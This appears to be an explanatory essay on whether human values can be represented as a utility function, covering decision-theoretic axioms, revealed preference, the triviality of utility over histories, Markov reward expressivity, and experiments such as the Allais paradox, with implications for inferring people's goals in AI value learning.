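# Can human values be represented as a utility function, and what does the answer change for inferring people's goals?

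## What is a utility function, and what would it mean for one to represent a person's values?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the person prefers. The idea is central to economics and to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine into choices. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed it from both fields. Many of them define what a machine should pursue as a function for it to maximise, and some hope to learn that function from people. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued for most of a century over whether human values have the structure that such a function needs. Anyone who wants to help a person must first work out what that person wants, and it is not obvious how much this task depends on whether those wants fit on a single scale.

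### From a ranking to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who can go to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. That ranking is her preference ordering over the three cities, written A ≺ B ≺ C, where X ≺ Y means that she prefers Y to X. Similarly, X ∼ Y means that she finds the two equally good, and X ≼ Y means that she finds Y at least as good as X.

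A function u represents her ordering if, for any two options X and Y, u(X) ≤ u(Y) exactly when X ≼ Y. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can represent her ordering of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and so can −50, 0 and a million. Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a woman called Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better options on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as the numbers rise up the page. This works only if every option has a line and no option sits on two lines. With a finite set of options, those two requirements are enough for a utility function to exist.

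They can fail when a person has a preferential gap between two options, meaning she prefers neither but does not find them equally good. Her preference ordering then leaves the pair unranked, and Jill's sheet of paper has no place for it.

Even when the list is complete, the numbers represent only the order, which becomes a problem when chance is involved. The traveller might have to choose between Bangkok for certain and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If her utility is 2 for Bangkok and 1 and 10 for the other two cities, the toss averages 5.5 and is the better choice. If Bangkok's utility is 9 instead, the toss still averages 5.5, but Bangkok is better. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking of cities, so the ranking alone can't determine which option she should choose.

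### Measuring with lotteries

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, addressed this problem by using gambles to measure preferences. Suppose the traveller must choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and Bangkok when it is close to 0. At some value in between, say *p* = 3/4, she finds the two options equally good.

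Now set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾

She is indifferent between Bangkok and this lottery, so u(Bangkok) = ¾, three quarters of the way from her worst option to her best. If she had instead been indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, u(Bangkok) would be 0.1, only slightly above Amsterdam.

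The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, the same lottery gives Bangkok a utility of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 5 = 4. The new function is u′ = 4u + 1, and it ranks every gamble the same way. For example, the coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff is worse than Bangkok on both scales, by ½ to ¾ on the first and 3 to 4 on the second. The relative sizes of the steps also stay the same. On both scales, going from Amsterdam to Bangkok is worth three times as much as going from Bangkok to Cardiff. But the zero point changes, and so do the ratios between utilities. Cardiff's utility is a third higher than Bangkok's on the first scale and a quarter higher on the second. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, therefore does not count the position of the zero as a real fact about the person.

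Two travellers can therefore share the ranking and the 3/4, and so have the same utility function, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Without further assumptions, we can't use the numbers to compare one person's utility with another's.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The measurement above depends on the assumption that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on her preferences, usually called axioms. In what follows, {*p*X, (1−*p*)Y} is a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Y otherwise, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries.

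- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. For all X and Y, X ≼ Y or Y ≼ X.
- Transitivity: if she finds Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then she finds Z at least as good as X. If X ≼ Y and Y ≼ Z, then X ≼ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which of them she prefers. For all X, Y and Z, and every *p* above 0 and up to 1, X ≼ Y if and only if {*p*X, (1−*p*)Z} ≼ {*p*Y, (1−*p*)Z}.
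- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If X ≼ Y ≼ Z, there is a *p* between 0 and 1 such that {*p*X, (1−*p*)Z} ∼ Y.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Independence requires her to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when she compares them. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. This can hold even for death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a tiny chance of death for a large chance of ten dollars.

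Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M). EU(L) is the expected utility of L, the sum of *p*ₖ × u(Oₖ) over its possible outcomes Oₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of Oₖ. Any other function v that represents the same preferences in this way has the form v = *a*u + *b*, with *a* positive, as in the two scales for the cities.

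The harder half of the proof shows what each axiom is for. Continuity means that each outcome between the best and the worst is as good as some gamble between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a lottery to be replaced by its matching gamble. For example, if Cardiff is the best outcome and Amsterdam the worst, Bangkok might be as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is then as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is the expected utility of the toss. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and a bigger chance is better. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the comparisons form one ranking.

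The theorem is an "if and only if" statement, so it provides no evidence that anybody meets the conditions, and real choices violate them in well-documented ways. Whether a reasonable person must meet them requires a separate argument. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known. The traveller knows the odds of each lottery, as a gambler does at roulette, but a mountaineer deciding whether to risk a summit doesn't know the odds. In 1954, Leonard Savage removed this assumption by using a longer list of axioms, from which he derived a person's probabilities as well as her utilities.

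The axioms also don't specify what a person should want. They don't require people to be selfish, although economic models often feature selfish people and readers sometimes take selfishness to be part of the theory. If it matters to someone that she herself does not lie, the description of each outcome can include whether she lied, and her utility function can give that as much weight as she does.

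### As if, or in the head?

If the traveller satisfies the axioms, the theorem shows that she chooses as if she were maximising a utility function. It does not show that she consults her utilities and picks the highest. Her preferences come first, and the function is a compact way of writing them down. Hausman insists that utility indicates where an option stands in a person's ranking and is not something the person is after. If Jill takes a banana over an apple, she does so because she prefers the banana, and adding that the banana has more utility does not further explain her choice.

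Philosophers tend to treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists tend to think they merely represent preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these the mentalistic and behaviouristic readings. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the economists' side, arguing that even someone who wants to explain choices in the everyday language of belief and desire should read the preferences in a decision model behaviourally.

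Buchak distinguishes two disputes that are mixed together here. The first is about whether utility corresponds to anything real in the mind, such as strength of desire. Psychological realists think it does, and formalists think it doesn't. The second is about whether a person's preferences define her utilities or are only a means of discovering them. Positions in the two disputes can be combined, so one can hold, for example, that utilities are real and that they are partly defined by the role they play in preference.

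I doubt the theorem can help the realist much.

Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* starts from an observation Lyle Zynda made in 2000. If a person's preferences can be described as maximising expected utility, with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, they can also be described as maximising some other quantity, with beliefs that break those laws. The two descriptions may be different theories of the mind or different notations for the same theory. Either way, a good fit does not show that the mind computes expected utility.

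The dispute affects what counts as a mistake. If a utility function is only a summary of orderly preferences, a person with disorderly preferences has no utility function that she could fail to maximise. But if her utilities are facts about her desires, she can fail to maximise them. Buchak describes someone who usually gets up at seven to run but sometimes oversleeps. Most people would say that she prefers to exercise in the morning and sometimes fails to, because they interpret her behaviour as a whole rather than one morning at a time.

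### Choices, preferences and values

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed doing without such judgements. On his theory of revealed preference, a person who takes X when she could have had Y shows that she finds X at least as good. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can build a complete and transitive ranking from them. Completeness then needs almost no extra assumption, because a person who faces a choice always does something, even if she only walks away.

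Hausman has two main objections to equating preference with choice. The first is that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy wants Elizabeth to accept his proposal, but accepting is up to her. The second is that choices depend on beliefs. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could in fact have eloped with her, so the revealed-preference account implies that he preferred death to eloping. He did not prefer death; he didn't know she was alive. Appealing to the choices he would make in imaginary situations doesn't solve the problem, because those choices depend on what he would believe in them. The objections seem decisive, but choices can still be evidence of preference when combined with an account of the person's beliefs.

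A preference is better understood as a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered. Values are the things a person cares about, such as honesty, her children or a quiet life, and they give her reasons for her preferences. Two people may both prefer returning a lost wallet to keeping it, one out of honesty and the other out of fear of getting caught. The same utility function over those two options would represent both people's preferences. Their utility functions would differ if the options included keeping the wallet when nobody could find out, but each function would still record only how that person ranks the options, not why.

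With these distinctions in place, the statement that a utility function can represent a person turns out to cover three claims:

- The choice claim: a utility function describes what people choose.
- The value claim: a utility function describes what people value.
- The reflection claim: a utility function describes what people would value after ideal reflection, with all the time, information and clear thinking they could use.

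A smoker might buy a packet every morning, wish he did not, and never have thought hard about how much a long life is worth to him. His purchases bear on the choice claim, his wish bears on the value claim, and the reflection claim concerns a conclusion he has not yet reached. Experiments in which people choose inconsistently count against the choice claim but may not count against the reflection claim. Conversely, a proof that ideally rational people have utility functions would not show that the smoker has one now.

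*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post on AI safety, separates the hypothesis that utility functions are a useful model of human preferences from the hypothesis that a given person's values would converge on some utility function, given the time and resources to reflect. Some people accept one claim and reject the other. One commenter on the post, for example, grants that people are not perfect utility maximisers but defends utility theory as a theory of what a person can coherently value on reflection.

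Much work in AI is less careful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) lists three assumptions researchers make when learning preferences from behaviour: that behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that utility or reward functions can represent human preferences, and that preferences are an adequate stand-in for values. Each could be false while the others were true. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 87% relied on utility maximisation in some form. These figures are rough, partly because the sample grew out of citations to four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, a method with reward maximisation built in. The annotators also agreed only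 about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all.

### Why a helper has to care

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from their behaviour, including what they say. Philosophers were interested in it long before computer scientists were. Ramsey wanted to infer a person's degrees of belief from their preferences among bets, and David Lewis later proposed that we interpret other people by assuming that they maximise expected utility given their beliefs and desires. As Buchak notes, this is hard to reconcile with the fact that people seem to violate expected utility theory and we can still understand them.

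Two further terms come from the study of machines that learn by trial and error. A policy describes what a person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise, but it doesn't include the person's aims. A reward function gives a number R to each state or action, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of these numbers, R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(sₙ).

Adding up rewards limits which preferences a reward function can represent. Suppose a person eats out on two evenings and likes variety, so that one Thai and one Italian meal is better than two Thai meals and also better than two Italian ones. No pair of numbers for "Thai" and "Italian" can reproduce this, because R(Thai) + R(Italian) is exactly halfway between 2R(Thai) and 2R(Italian) and cannot exceed both. Letting the reward depend on what came before solves the problem, because "Thai after Italian" can then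 have its own number. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a utility function from human behaviour, treats utility and reward functions as interchangeable provided that both can depend on history.

The essay also explains why someone would want the utility function and not just the policy. A machine that copies a person's policy also copies their mistakes, so it can at best do as well as they do, but one that works from the person's goals might do better. Copying can also fail to help at all. Someone who makes coffee every morning wants a robot to help make it, not to drink coffee too.

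But a helper who goes beyond copying acts on a representation of the person, so errors in the representation cause errors in the help. If a woman has a preferential gap between her career and living near her parents, a helper who has filled the gap with numbers will move her across the country for a large enough pay rise, although she never accepted that trade-off. If the numbers describe what she would value after years of reflection, the helper may override what she wants today. If they describe only what people choose, a helper in the tomb of the Capulets would pass Romeo the poison, when a better helper would tell him that Juliet is alive. Romeo's behaviour is consistent with wanting to die, and also with wanting to elope with Juliet but believing she is dead. To tell which it is, the helper needs to know something about his beliefs as well as his choice.

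## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising a utility function?

A third possible explanation of Romeo's choice, besides a wish to die or a false belief about Juliet, is that he wanted to do exactly what he did. We can write this as a utility function in one line, and the same line works for any person.

### The construction

A history is a full record of what has happened to a person and what she has done so far. Her policy fixes what she would do after each history. Now define:

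U(h, a) = 1 if her policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

She scores 1, the highest possible score, at every step, so she maximises U. The definition needs one repair if her actions affect how long she lives, because a departure that loses her 1 point at one step might let her live for many more steps and score 1 at each. Setting U to 0 at every step after the first departure solves this.

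Even behaviour that isn't sensible can be described as maximising a utility function, but the utilities may have to belong to something other than the objects being chosen. Suppose someone pays a penny to trade A for B, another to trade B for C, and a third to trade C for A. If utilities belong to the objects, her trades require u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C). Together these imply u(A) > u(A), which is impossible, so no utility function over the objects represents her trades.

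A utility function over histories can easily represent her. Suppose she starts with A, and three times a trader offers her the next object in the cycle for a penny. Her policy is to accept, so each acceptance scores 1.

| History | She ends with | She has paid | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every offer | A | nothing | 0 |
| A → B, then refuses | B | 1 penny | 1 |
| A → B → C, then refuses | C | 2 pennies | 2 |
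| A → B → C → A | A | 3 pennies | 3 |

In the four other possible histories, she refuses an offer and accepts a later one, and these score 1 or 2. Going all the way round therefore scores highest, although she ends up with the object she started with and three pennies less.

Paying to trade in a circle can make sense. If A, B and C are Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, she has paid three fares and ended up at home, and most people would say that she has been on holiday. Whether her trades were foolish depends on what she cares about, which the list of trades doesn't include.

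The construction also works for people who violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Even if someone's choices between lotteries break Independence, U still assigns 1 to each of them, because her history includes which lottery she chose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out some behaviour only because it assumes that a prize has the same utility whichever lottery it came from.

### Why the result is empty

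In this sense it is true that humans have a utility function. It is equally true of a thermostat.

The function predicts nothing new, because filling in its values for tomorrow requires knowing what the person will do tomorrow. Her past choices fix only the part of U that covers the past, and countless functions agree on that part and disagree about the rest. It also can't mark anything as a mistake. Romeo's poison scores 1 and eloping with Juliet scores 0. (The same function causes trouble for goal inference later, as a reward that copies the policy and pairs with a planner that greedily collects it.)

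Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, grants that a complicated enough utility function could in principle model anybody. But so could countless other models, and he asks which is the most useful and the least likely to mislead our intuitions. He thinks utility functions are good for designing a machine that should have stable preferences, but describe people badly because people's preferences aren't stable. A utility function does not explain where a person's wants come from, why they change, or what happens while she decides.

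Sotala's alternative is decision field theory, published by Busemeyer and Townsend in 1993, which he had discovered two days before writing. Suppose option A gains 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while option B loses 500 in the first case and gains 500 in the second. Under expected utility theory, A is better exactly when the first event is more likely. In decision field theory, a person's attention moves between the two events. She leans towards A while thinking about the first and towards B while thinking about the second, and she chooses when her accumulated preference for one option reaches a threshold. People in a hurry have a low threshold and tend to stick with the status quo, while people who take longer are more likely to find the better option. A utility function alone makes no predictions about hesitation.

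Some commenters on the post defended utility functions on Sotala's own terms. They argued that economists who assume people do a decent job of maximising something simple can predict that demand will fall when a price rises, and that a more complicated model is worth the trouble only if it predicts better. Sotala agreed that he should have said this in the post, but added that he had mainly been thinking about models of values, although he found models of behaviour suspect too.

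Another commenter offered the 1-and-0 function as a "wrapper" for any computable model of a person. The wrapper runs the model, assigns 1 to the action it outputs and 0 to the others, then takes the action with the highest number. Critics replied that this isn't a model, since it needs the action before it can assign the utility. When Sotala asked what the wrapper was good for, the commenter said that it allows comparisons between different kinds of agent, such as a human and a machine. This answer is weak because each function contains only a policy, so one might as well compare the policies directly. The economists' version is useful because they assume that the function is simple, and the wrapper drops that assumption.

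### Maximising without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction in 2018 against an argument about advanced AI. According to "coherence arguments", anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a strategy when another would always do at least as well and sometimes better. A very capable machine would avoid such strategies and so look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people concluded that it would pursue goals, and that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous.

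*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply as a short argument. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. Shah's example is a robot that twitches forever. It maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch, but it makes no plans to protect its future twitching, and if it breaks down, breaking down at that moment was optimal too.

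The commenter calls this technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Other critics say the coherence arguments only ever claimed that an agent should maximise expected utility if it cares about outcomes. Shah can accept that, because it still takes a separate argument to show that an agent cares about outcomes. For people, that argument is easy to make, since they plan and find another route when a bridge closes. But this evidence comes from watching people, not from the theorem.

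### The same move in ethics

Moral philosophers call their version of this move consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Opponents object that it can be wrong to break a promise even when breaking it has the best results. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's method for answering them, which is to take whatever matters morally in the opposing theory and build it into the outcomes. A broken promise then counts as a bad outcome in itself, and if the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, it counts as worse than any amount of other badness. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this method works for every plausible theory.

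Sometimes counting more kinds of outcome as bad isn't enough to describe a choice as maximising a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, but two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by giving Abe a ranking of his own, on which breaking his promise is worse than letting two other people break theirs.

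Brown proved that some theories resist the treatment. In his model, a choice is a finite set of possible worlds, and a moral theory picks out the permissible worlds in each set. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds whose top-ranked options are always the permissible ones. He shows that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which worlds are permissible does not depend on who is choosing.
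- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Brown recovers the ranking from choices between pairs. Option y ranks at least as high as x if y is permissible when x is the only alternative. The ban on dilemmas makes this ranking complete. Dominance rules out cycles, because if x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, all three would be wrong when all three were available, which would be a dilemma.

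Common sense about Abe violates agent neutrality, while a theory that only requires us to do nearly as well as possible violates dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the threshold is 96 (80% of 120), so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold drops to 80, so 100 and 80 are both permissible. No single ranking fits both cases, because it would have to place 100 above 80 in the first and level with it in the second.

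Agent neutrality doesn't matter for one person's utility function, but dominance does. Dominance rules out behaviour only if the same world can appear in two different choices, which never happens if the description of each world includes the list of available options. Brown concedes a similar point about agent neutrality, which would rule out nothing if no two people could ever face the same worlds. The trader used the same loophole when her first A and her last A counted as different things.

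*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Brown on one side of the debate and Dreier, Portmore and Martin Peterson on the other. Much of their disagreement is about how finely outcomes may be divided and how many rankings may be used. *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* uses Peterson's work to argue for consequentialism on the grounds that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, while theories of rights and duties can't account for the importance of consequences. This argument gives representation too much credit, because a format that can reproduce almost any verdict is no evidence for the views of the people who use it. Brown welcomes the limits his proof sets, because they mean that consequentialism has content.

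### What gives the claim content

The claim that someone has a utility function becomes informative when some behaviour would refute it. One way to make it refutable is to assign utility to outcomes and not to histories. If only the object in her hand matters, no utility function fits the trader's choices. But this is too strict for most people, who care how they came by their money as well as how much they have. A more reasonable rule lets utility depend on the past, but only on the features the person cares about, and somebody then has to decide which features those are.

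It also matters whether an option keeps the same utility when the day, the wording or the other options change. If it does, a person's choice on Monday is evidence about her choice on Tuesday, and a reversal is inconsistent with the function.

The function should also be compact, or much shorter than a list of the behaviour it describes. Ten cities form 45 pairs, but ten numbers determine the choice in every pair and in every lottery over the cities. The 1-and-0 function is as long as the policy itself, which for twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row must cover more than a million situations. Compactness alone doesn't exclude the trader, since "she likes trading" is a short description. But that description implies that she would also pay to trade B back for A. If she refuses, the description is wrong, whereas the 1-and-0 function can still fit her behaviour by giving the refusal a 1.

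### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn by trial and error, usually use Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. They have worked out exactly what this restriction excludes.

Keeping a promise is enough to cause trouble. On Monday a man either promises to phone his sister on Friday or makes no promise. On Friday he either phones or reads. If he promised, he would rather phone, and if he didn't, he would rather read. With one number for each action, his preferences require:

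R(promise) + R(phone) > R(promise) + R(read)

R(no promise) + R(read) > R(no promise) + R(phone)

The top line implies that R(phone) is greater than R(read), and the bottom line implies the reverse, so no such numbers exist. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot earns a reward for reaching the office only if it has already visited the coffee machine, so its position alone can't determine the reward.

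Letting the reward depend on the past solves both problems, as it did for the Thai and Italian meals in the previous section. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool for this, the reward machine, which stores just enough of the past to determine the reward from the current step and the stored information. For the promise, the machine only needs to store whether the man owes a call, rather than the whole history.

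In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples amounts to watering a plant on Saturday, Sunday or both. If these three acceptable policies must score equally, watering on either day adds nothing when the plant is also watered on the other, so never watering scores just as well. If they may score differently, a point for each watering ranks all three above never watering. Allowing different scores doesn't help with a preference for variety, such as preferring one Thai and one Italian meal to two of either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov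 rewards cannot express an ordering with this structure and that reward machines can.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. The hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. If a person's preferences over histories, and over lotteries between them, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then she has a utility function u over histories. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step changes u. These rewards always sum to the total change in u, so the hypothesis is trivially true in this case, but computing them may require remembering the whole history.

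For a Markov reward, preferences must also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the history that begins with step t and continues with A. The condition requires that, for any A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient. An opening step can thus shrink the difference between two continuations, or erase it, but can never reverse it. Making a promise does reverse it, because phoning becomes better than reading when it would otherwise have been worse. Completeness is among the five conditions, so these rewards also leave no room for preferential gaps, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

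*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it expresses. Anyone who infers a person's goals in a language that can't express them will misread that person. A helper that watches what the man does on Fridays but keeps no record of his promises will see him phone on some Fridays and read on others. It will conclude that he is fickle, although he always keeps his word.

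## Do people's choices fit a utility function?

Experimenters test utility functions that, unlike the 1-and-0 function, give a sum of money or a bottle of wine the same utility in every question. Some patterns of choice fit no such function, and experimenters have looked for these patterns since the 1950s.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais described the most famous of these patterns in 1953. In the usual modern version, a person chooses an option and then draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The option determines what each ticket pays.

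| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

She chooses between A and B and then, separately, between C and D. Many people pick A because it makes them rich for certain, and D because an 11% chance and a 10% chance look about the same, while five million is a lot more than one million.

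No utility function yields both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5)

Preferring D to C requires

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves the same inequality the other way round. The contradiction holds whatever the three numbers are, so it doesn't matter how cautious she is. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so Independence requires her to ignore them. She can escape only by describing the outcomes more finely, as the trader did. If "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is worse for her than plain nothing, the two u(0)s are different numbers and the contradiction disappears.

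In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a milder version to 72 people, with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. People first chose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain 2,400. The second choice removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. This time 83% chose the gamble on 2,500. In all, 61% of the people made the more popular choice both times.

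These answers helped motivate prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility theory. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions in 2020 with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found mostly the same patterns, though often weaker. Nilsson and Juslin respond in *Replications will not help* that the paradoxes reveal little about people's preferences over risk, however well they replicate.

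One reason for caution is that people choose a little randomly. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied the common ratio effect, which is closely related to the Allais pattern. Participants might choose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, or between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Multiplying both chances in the first pair by 0.2 gives the second, so an expected utility maximiser who takes the $23 option in one pair must take it in the other. Participants took the safer option 74% of the time in pairs like the first, but 15 percentage points less often in pairs like the second.

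That drop need not mean that anyone's preference changed. Multiplying both chances by 0.2 also shrinks the gap between the two expected utilities to a fifth, and a person who makes small random errors in judging the options will pick the worse one more often when the gap is small. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to value the gambles in a way that these errors could not distort, and found no systematic preference behind the effect.

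Noise explains the Allais choices less well. Both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions amount to comparing 0.34u(2,400) with 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0), so the difference in expected utility between the options is the same in each. Equal noise would therefore produce equal shares choosing the 2,400 option, and extra noise in the second question would pull that share towards a half. Neither comes close to explaining the observed drop from 82% to 17%.

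### Do preferences run in circles?

A person who violates Independence may still have a complete ranking, which is enough to assign numbers like those on Jill's lined paper. Cyclic preferences like the trader's would make even that impossible.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, shown as wheels. From the first wheel to the last, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The difference in odds between neighbouring wheels is hard to see, so a person may choose the larger prize. Between the first wheel and the last, the difference is obvious, so she may choose the better odds. If she does both, she prefers the first wheel to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

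Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cyclic preferences. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a person as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time, and by that rule several of the eight had cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the majority rule. They imagine a professor whose student regularly offers her a choice of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though on each day she ranked the three places by distance, which can't produce a cycle.

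Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Let P(xy) be the probability that a person chooses x over y, and suppose that her ranking varies but is transitive at every moment. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. The first two must coincide at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1 of the time, so

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

The professor passes, because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Suppose a colleague chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 70% of the time. The colleague fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Under the majority rule, the professor fails and the colleague passes, since the colleague's majority choices form a consistent ranking.

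Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one broke them by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose between Tversky's gambles with the prizes raised for inflation, gambles with equal expected winnings, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals, which gave 54 sets of choices. Two sets, both from the same student, broke the inequalities significantly, and a 5% test would flag two or three by chance alone. Simulations suggest that the test would have detected about 77% of alternative patterns, so a weak test does not explain why so few violations were found.

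The test can miss intransitive preferences. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all occasions, and has the reverse preferences on the rest. Her preferences are never transitive, but she chooses each option half the time in every pair, so she passes the test because ½ + ½ − ½ is below 1. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that some mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the simpler account. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes their assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. If people instead keep a ranking for a while and make errors, experimenters have to look at which choices occur together, not only at how often a person makes each one.

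Other researchers do find cycles. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people who violated the majority rule in the way a model of their decision process predicted. These people could still use the professor's defence, but it is less convincing when a model predicts the direction of the cycle.

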